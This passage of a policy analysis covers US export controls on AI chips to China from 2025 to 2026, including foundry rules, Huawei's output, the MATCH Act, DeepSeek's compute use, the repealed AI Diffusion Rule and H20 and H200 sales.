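The January 2025 foundry due diligence rule reversed the burden of proof. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS presumes that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if the foundry makes it with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with transistors that are not flat. A foundry knows which process it is using, so it does not have to rely on what the customer says. The presumption also covers many harmless chips, such as those in phones and cars, and the rule gives three ways to rebut it.

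A foundry may accept what 33 BIS-approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, state about their own chips. Other designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, and no Chinese parent company, count as "authorised" for a time if they give the foundry information that it passes to BIS every quarter. Alternatively, either a foundry that packages the chip itself or one of 24 approved packaging companies can confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chips without HBM can qualify under a somewhat higher limit.

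The House committee calls the transistor allowance a "fundamental flaw", and the H100's figures support this criticism. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with 30 billion transistors that used them equally well would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the licence limit of 4,800. For chips with the H100's performance density, the limit is only 1,600, which such a chip would reach with about 8 billion transistors. A chip above the performance limits still legally needs a licence, but the foundry has less reason to doubt a customer who says the chip is within them.

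Officials have been slow to apply the strictest parts of the rule. Authorised designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a member of the House has called for the government to enforce the checks on chipmakers' customers.

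BIS narrowed the allowance in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which removed some of the ways designers in higher-risk countries could overcome the presumption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the Korean trade paper ETNews, explains that confirmation of the transistor count by a foundry or packaging company no longer helps a designer that is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or has its ultimate parent there. Nor does it help designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips divided into pieces small enough to pass.

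A Singaporean designer can still apply to join the approved list, but under the 2025 criteria a designer with a Chinese parent company can only apply for a licence, even if its chip is meant for a car. This is much broader than a limit on AI chips, and foundries outside China will bear some of the cost. 이 reported fears of lost orders at Samsung's foundry and at South Korean packaging companies, since smaller designers had been the main users of the transistor allowance. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean.

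### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

Without TSMC, Huawei depends on SMIC. All of China's chip designers compete for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity, and MERICS estimates that Huawei has access to up to 70% of it. The House committee says that SMIC has yet to make "advanced" logic chips at production volume. That seems inconsistent with the hundreds of thousands of AI chips Huawei has sold, unless "advanced" means newer than 7 nanometres.

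SMIC's yields have been improving from a low level. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. In August 2025, it reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. A second foundry, Huali Microelectronics, was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai, according to a Reuters report cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Huali's factory was not on the Entity List at the time, and the committee warned that the factory might have all its machines before governments agreed to restrict it.

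The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, consists of two 910B dies in one package. Doubling the 910B's figures gives a fair estimate of what it can do:

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | about 780 | 990 |
| TPP | about 12,500 | 15,832 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 80 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | about 3.2 | 3.35 |

On paper, the 910C has nearly four-fifths of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, and almost the same memory speed. But the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly three times as many as the 910C.

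The comparison also leaves out software. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a model to Huawei's alternative takes a lot of work. In 2025, MERICS described Huawei's chips as prone to frequent random crashes and reported that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had considered the 910C inadequate for training. Huawei's chips are more useful for inference, and the company can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, which uses more electricity, but China has plenty.

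In 2024 Huawei was much closer to replacing the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips in China than their memory speed. Nvidia sold China more than a million H20s that year, at least five times as many as the 200,000 AI chips Huawei sold. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Bs, the H20s had only about twice their combined arithmetic speed, because the export rules had made the H20 so slow at arithmetic. The H20s had more than twelve times their combined memory speed, which matters most for answering users.

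### The memory shortage and the forecasts for 2026

Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of computer memory, had not reached mass production of HBM when the House committee wrote in 2026, which left China with "virtually no domestic supply". HBM is hard to make because manufacturers have to stack thin memory chips and connect them through thousands of tiny vertical holes, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design but did not identify the manufacturer.

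Each 910C takes eight memory stacks. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Sophgo, enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs if Huawei received them all and wasted none. Huawei would need about 12 million stacks to finish that many chips. Once Huawei has used up its stock of South Korean memory, a memory shortage could limit its output even if SMIC's yields keep rising.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because they count different things. American officials put the maximum for 2025 at about 200,000 advanced AI chips, a figure the committee repeats. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. Since each 910C contains two dies, 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis based its estimate on memory supply instead. It expected CXMT to make about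 two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

Estimates based on SMIC's current production leave out the dies Huawei got from TSMC, and those based on CXMT's leave out the memory Huawei imported. Huawei is presumably counting on both stocks for its plan, and on improvements in yield that may not come. The forecasts for 2026 are therefore less contradictory than they look, since Huawei could make 600,000 chips in one year by drawing on its stocks and be unable to do it again. The lower figures are a better guide to what China can sustain without imports, unless CXMT or Huawei's unnamed supplier learns to make HBM in volume.

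Beijing seems to see imports as a way to gain time. The committee quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

### The MATCH Act and the allies

The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to close the gaps in machine controls with the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. The committee says the bill would have American diplomats first ask allies to adopt matching restrictions. If gaps remained, the United States would close them itself, through foreign direct product rules, limits on American content or controls on end use. Restrictions on the most important machines would apply to every buyer in China. Servicing a controlled machine in an advanced Chinese factory would be a violation even if the original sale had been lawful.

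Washington can put pressure on ASML because the company's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in California. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales under threat at up to $9 billion. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. ASML has called the bill a terrible idea that would speed up China's development of its own machines.

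The Dutch government also objects on principle to the bill's reach beyond American territory, because it holds that each country should decide its own export controls. Members of the Dutch parliament have urged the government to resist, and some want protective measures at the European level, 快科技 reported in November 2026. The Dutch objection is mainly to who decides, since the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China for seven years and has tightened its own rules more than once.

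Japan is under the same pressure to align with the United States. Its 2023 list covers more kinds of machine than the Dutch one, but an American ban covering all of China would cut further into Tokyo Electron's sales, and Japanese manufacturers depend on Chinese minerals. South Korea is worried instead about Samsung's and SK Hynix's large memory factories in China, which need American equipment. The United States withdrew the companies' standing permission to import it in 2025 and then granted approvals for one year at a time. Both companies lose little by not selling HBM to China while demand elsewhere exceeds what they can make. Taiwan has moved closest to the American position. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply either one.

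The State Department has also tried a more cooperative approach. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to work together to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Japan and South Korea signed the founding declaration. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing, and Taiwan took part as a guest. The declaration is not binding, so members do not have to restrict exports and can still oppose the MATCH Act.

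On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might slip into the new year. Late that day, negotiators in Congress released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the MATCH Act and two bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Lawmakers in both parties backed the new controls, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote.

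## January to May 2025: DeepSeek's cheap model and the plan to license chips worldwide

In mid-January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a plan to license exports of AI chips to most of the world. Within a week, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had been released little more than four months earlier. DeepSeek valued the chip time used to train V3, the model R1 was built on, at less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors questioned whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. Opponents of the controls asked why Washington was extending limits that DeepSeek seemed to have overcome.

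### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. It trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 rule. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) arrives at the cost by multiplying chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
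|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion words or parts of words | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training on answers and reasoning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each word or part of a word in the training text, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. To finish the main training in the reported time, each chip had to average about 343 trillion operations per second, or 17% of its top 8-bit speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a more general formula and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. It concluded that V3 followed the known relationship between a model's size, its training text and the computing it needs.

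DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and trial runs on the model's design and data, so it leaves out any failed experiments. It also leaves out salaries, and it counts the chips at a rental price rather than the cost of buying them. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, before servers and networking. DeepSeek had access to many more chips. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates a July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, notes that the company publicly acknowledged having 10,000 A100s. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate for one successful training run, but a newcomer would have to spend much more to produce V3.

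### Where the saving came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it divides most of them into small groups called experts and uses only 37 billion for each word. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each word. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many as V3. Llama also used about eleven times as many parameters per word, on a similar amount of text, so V3's use of experts could account for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

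DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers and kept the chips calculating while data moved between them, which removed most of the delay from the H800's slower links. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, has alleged that Nvidia helped DeepSeek reach this efficiency. The Standard reported that his letter described the help as ordinary technical support to a customer with no publicly known military ties at the time.

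### Whether efficiency defeats the controls

On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because they pushed Chinese engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Meanwhile, American companies lost sales. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* made the more modest claim that even effective controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the best.

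In *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) answered that V3 and R1 fitted a long-standing trend. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, and it is cheaper to follow a path that others have found. Egan added that DeepSeek was widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on its models' outputs. Richer laboratories can also use the new methods, and the country with the most computing can run the most experiments to find further savings.

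The two sides are partly answering different questions. If an American laboratory has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 10,000, and both adopt a method that halves the computing they need, each can do twice as much and the American lead is still tenfold. But the Chinese laboratory can now build a model that used to require 20,000 chips. Efficiency therefore leaves the controls useful for keeping a lead but much less useful for denying China any particular ability. If the worry is a model that can help design weapons, an American lead offers little protection once China has such a model too.

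At Egan's rate of improvement, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power would need a little over two years to match the rival's current model through efficiency gains alone.

### What DeepSeek has told the public about its chips

DeepSeek's statements mostly support Egan. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, attributing half of that to weaker designs and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. Liang made this estimate before V3, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls had already made China more efficient.

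A year after V3, the paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported reasoning scores comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-5 but narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models. It attributed the gap in knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less arithmetic in training, and DeepSeek promised to use more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the larger of two successors, V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per word and was trained on 33 trillion words or parts of words. That comes to about three times the arithmetic used to train V3.

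V4-Pro is also a good test of whether efficiency can replace chips when a company has to serve customers. On very long texts, it needs 27% as much arithmetic per word as V3.2 and a tenth of the memory for storing the conversation. But when DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April 2026, it charged up to twelve times as much for it as for the smaller V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Geo News (2026). V4-Pro has less than six times as many parameters as Flash and uses less than four times as many per word, so the larger price gap looks like a way to ration scarce chips. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected the problem to last until Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in quantity in the second half of the year. DeepSeek cut the price by three quarters in May but did not say whether Huawei's supply was the reason.

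In July 2026 someone leaked other remarks attributed to Liang, presented as a record of a meeting with investors. Liang has not confirmed the record. In the translation published by The Low Down, Liang says that American laboratories started earlier and had more chips, but that only time, not money or chips, would fix DeepSeek's shortage of high-quality training data. Liang also says that American companies take cost less seriously because they do not have to. That is close to the Brookings argument, although a company can learn to economize because of a shortage and still be worse off for it.

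### Which chips trained V4

In February 2026, before V4 came out, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation. The official believed the chips were in Inner Mongolia, which could mean a violation of the export controls, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not explain how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, Arab News reported. When V4 came out in April, DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model, Fortune (2026) reported. The V4 paper reports that DeepSeek tested a method for speeding up the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

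Unemployment Labs published the best public evidence, Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, in November 2026. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers in an arrangement that depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue searched for the starting values and chip layouts that would reproduce those traces in published models. V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, V4-Pro matched a Blackwell chip with 152, and V3 matched the older H100 generation. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

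The match identifies the chip that created the starting values. DePue infers that the same kind of chip was used for the training, which seems likely, though DeepSeek could have moved some of the work to Huawei's chips. A Blackwell match does not prove a violation, because it cannot show where the chips were, and DeepSeek might have used them in a foreign data centre, which American rules then allowed. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang says in the leaked minutes, which are unconfirmed, that Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s and that DeepSeek needs them less than its rivals do because it can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

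DePue estimates that V4-Pro's training took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. At the study's price of about $70,000 per chip, the central estimate means $140 million to $175 million of hardware. If the inference is right, DeepSeek followed its cheap model with one trained on expensive, advanced chips, which undermines the claim that efficiency had made such chips unnecessary. It would also reflect badly on the export controls, since a cluster that size is tiny beside Nvidia's annual output and apparently was not hard enough to obtain.

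DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a delay that short would correspond to American laboratories having only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much computing power. Their actual advantage in chips is much larger, so DeepSeek must have narrowed the gap in other ways, such as better methods or learning from its rivals' models.

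### A licence for the whole world

By the end of 2024 a seller needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China and several dozen other countries, but not to Malaysia or Singapore. Smugglers could avoid the requirement by ordering through a country it didn't cover. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was meant to prevent this by requiring a licence almost everywhere.

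The plan divided the world into three groups, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. Buyers in 18 allied countries and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips freely under an exception. China and other countries under an American arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates, got a presumption of approval up to a national cap and a policy of denial beyond it.

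BIS set the cap at a total processing performance of 790 million per country through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Large data centre companies that met security standards could apply for a general authorisation. An approved company based in the United States or certain allied countries could then build data centres around the world, except in embargoed countries, without a licence for each shipment. If officials failed to spot false buyers, the cap still limited how many chips could leak through any one country.

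The rule also controlled model weights, or parameters, which can be very expensive to produce but are stored in a file that a thief can copy. BIS required authorisation to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send weights anywhere except to embargoed countries. V3's training used about a thirtieth of the threshold number of operations. The cluster that trained it would have needed four and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

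The American control exempted published model weights and closed models weaker than the best published ones. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so every improvement in its free models would have reduced what the control covered.

### The retreat of May 2025

Nvidia objected that the rule covered technology already common in gaming computers and would push customers towards foreign suppliers. Oracle, which rents out computing from data centres worldwide, warned that American companies would lose most of the global market to Chinese ones. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that friendly countries could no longer count on getting enough American chips. The European Commission protested that the rule split the European Union by including only ten of its 27 members in the favoured group. Egan, who supports controls on China, found that even close allies had begun calling for AI computing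 that did not depend on the United States.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, filed its comment two days later anyway. FDD's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recommended that BIS keep the framework and judge countries by how well they screened foreign investment, protected research and matched American export controls. That would have given a country like Poland a way into the favoured group while making access harder for countries with close ties to China. The comment also raised concerns about Chinese investments in data centres and universities in the Gulf.

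President Trump announced chip deals in the Gulf that same week. Egan lists a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, an agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and more than $80 billion in AI investments between American and Saudi companies. The UAE would be able to import ten times as many chips each year as the old cap had allowed over three years, and the new chips were more than twice as fast as H100s. Five gigawatts is about half the power that all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. The deals were promises, and both countries still needed licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one.

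Supporters of the deals see chips as a way to tie wealthy countries to American technology before Huawei can supply them. Egan agrees in part, but would keep the most powerful training clusters in the United States and its closest allies and make security a condition of every sale. A negotiated deal can include stricter terms than a general rule, and Washington can withhold chips if the buyer breaks those terms. But a deal also depends on who is negotiating and what else they want from the buyer. In May 2025 the two governments had not yet worked out the security measures.

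### Repeal, and the return of country licences

The promised replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether parts of the old rule still applied, because some of them restated earlier BIS guidance. On 19 November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the old rule, including the control on model weights. It kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, and it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

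The same document added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS feared diversion there. Supporters of the worldwide system can cite this as an admission that they were right about the gap, and point to eighteen months of sales through it. Opponents can answer that BIS dealt with the problem by requiring licences for five countries, without capping exports to Poland or Switzerland.

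But the new licences do not limit the total a country can receive. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips are going into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Unemployment Labs. Each chip has a total processing performance of about 36,000, so the project's total is about 1.3 billion. The abandoned rule would have limited all of Malaysia to 790 million through 2027, though the project would not have counted towards that limit if an approved data centre company had built it.

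## April 2025 to November 2026: selling the H20 and H200 to China

In the spring of 2025, while BIS was preparing to abandon its worldwide licensing plan, the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. It allowed H20 sales again three months later, and by the end of the year President Trump had approved sales of the H200, which calculates nearly seven times as fast. Few H200s had reached the Chinese mainland by November 2026, largely because Beijing kept them out.

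### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia directly, without publishing a rule, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two, neither of which the 2023 rule had limited. Officials cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

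On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Becher calls this a quiet reversal in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the reversal to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets. He also wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Neither reason concerned supercomputers. The H20 had not changed since April, so either officials had overstated the risk then or they accepted it in July in return for something else.

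BIS began issuing licences in August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, according to the *Financial Times*. Nvidia and its American rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump said the first request had been for 20%. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation implementing the payment.

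The payment turned out to matter little because Nvidia sold few H20s. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any, but officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the weeks before the April ban. A 15% share of that $50 million would be $7.5 million.

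### Rare earths and the truce

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and hard drives, and China makes about nine-tenths of those magnets. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks some foreign car factories ran out of these supplies and stopped production. American companies could not quickly replace them, and Chinese officials could release them in stages as Washington made concessions.

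The next dispute began when BIS tried to stop listed companies from trading through unlisted subsidiaries. A rule published in the Federal Register on 30 September 2025 would automatically apply the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule would add their stakes together, so it would cover a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. It would have little effect on sales of advanced AI chips, because every company headquartered in China already needed a licence for those, but more on sales of the equipment, parts and software that unlisted Chinese companies can buy freely.

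On 9 October Beijing announced much broader rare earth controls. Some foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence for goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China was claiming control over foreign products, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States cut some tariffs and suspended the subsidiaries rule. BIS estimated that the suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications over the year. That understates the rule's effect, because many sellers would drop a customer instead of applying.

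The subsidiaries rule was due to return automatically in November 2026. Four days before the suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule on hold through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the truce. China made matching concessions after officials from both countries spoke by video, extending its pauses on tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States will also stay suspended until 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures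 on dual-use items export* (2026).

The truce had lasted a year, but both governments now renewed it for only about two months.

### How the H200 compares

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. He said the policy would protect national security and support American jobs. It excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

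The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. The B200 is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia was selling when Trump made the announcement:

| | H20 | H200 | Ceiling in the January 2026 rule | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | 296 | 1,979 | none | about 4,500 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | under 21,000 | about 36,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 141 | none | about 180 |
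| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4.0 | 4.8 | under 6.5 | about 8 |

The H200 is only about a fifth faster than the H20 at answering one user at a time, because that work depends on memory speed. It reads the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example in 14.6 milliseconds, compared with 17.5 for the H20. One H200 does the work of nearly seven H20s in training, which depends on arithmetic. The H200's approval therefore gave Chinese laboratories much more help with training new models than the H20 had.

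The B200 has 2.3 times the H200's arithmetic speed and about 1.7 times its memory speed. Nvidia was also preparing its next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026. Selling China a chip one generation behind while Nvidia moves on to the next resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had declared out of date in 2022.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. The rule moves applications for chips below both ceilings in the table from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It caps memory speed as well as TPP, which limits how far a designer could repeat the H20's combination of slow arithmetic and very fast memory. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule presumed denial. The Bureau seems to have set it with AMD in mind, since the rule names AMD's MI325X as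 eligible. That chip performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900.

An exporter must also show that sales to China will not take chips from American customers. Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States. The amount is measured in units in the rule's introduction and in combined TPP in the legal text, but both give the same limit for a single model. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The total includes all shipments since the chip first went on sale, so American purchases from 2024 still raise the Chinese allowance in 2026, even if American buyers have since moved to Blackwell. The cap applies to each product separately and does not limit China's total computing power.

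Another condition, which could be much stricter, requires the exporter to certify that making the chips will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so in a shortage almost any new H200 could displace a Blackwell chip. Nvidia could easily meet the condition with chips it already had in stock, but whether newly made chips qualified would depend on how strictly BIS interpreted the certification.

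The customer checks are meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The buyer must explain how it screens its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of expected remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application without BIS's approval. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing an open-weight model, which is how DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of theirs. BIS promises to check the certificates routinely, but the limits on inspections in China make it hard to verify a buyer's promise about who uses its computers.

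Before each shipment, an independent laboratory with American headquarters must test the chips in the United States, though it can test just a sample of each batch. It confirms the TPP, the memory's speed and capacity, and the speed of the links. A laboratory in Taiwan could take the same measurements, so requiring the tests to happen in the United States makes more sense as a way to collect the 25%. Chips sent straight from TSMC to China would never enter the United States, but the rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from American territory, so Nvidia has to import the chips first. In January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips, including the H200, but exempted chips that stay in American data centres. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) also explains the detour as a way for the government to collect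 the tariff.

This made the charge easier to defend legally than the 15% share, because the Constitution lets Congress tax imports and Congress has given the president some power over tariffs. But if the government earns money from each chip, it has a reason unrelated to security to approve sales.

### What reached China

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The same day, Reuters reported that a unit of ZTE was among the latest companies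 to receive approval for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. ZTE, a maker of telecommunications equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran.

Beijing was now the main obstacle to H200 sales. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000, but wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. This division suits the strengths of Huawei's chips and lets Chinese laboratories use Nvidia's for training, where they are hardest to replace.

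The first substantial deliveries came in August, when Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take some chips. The US allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* pointed out that Hong Kong, where those chips were supposed to stay, lacked the electricity to run them.

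By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Running them all at full power would take about 420 megawatts for the chips alone. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities were entering the mainland through intermediaries. By late October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese demand was clearly strong, so Beijing was withholding import approval against its own companies' wishes.

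Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, the company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 96,000. Most of the stockpile may therefore have been unsold or shipped after the quarter ended, or the two people may have overestimated its size.

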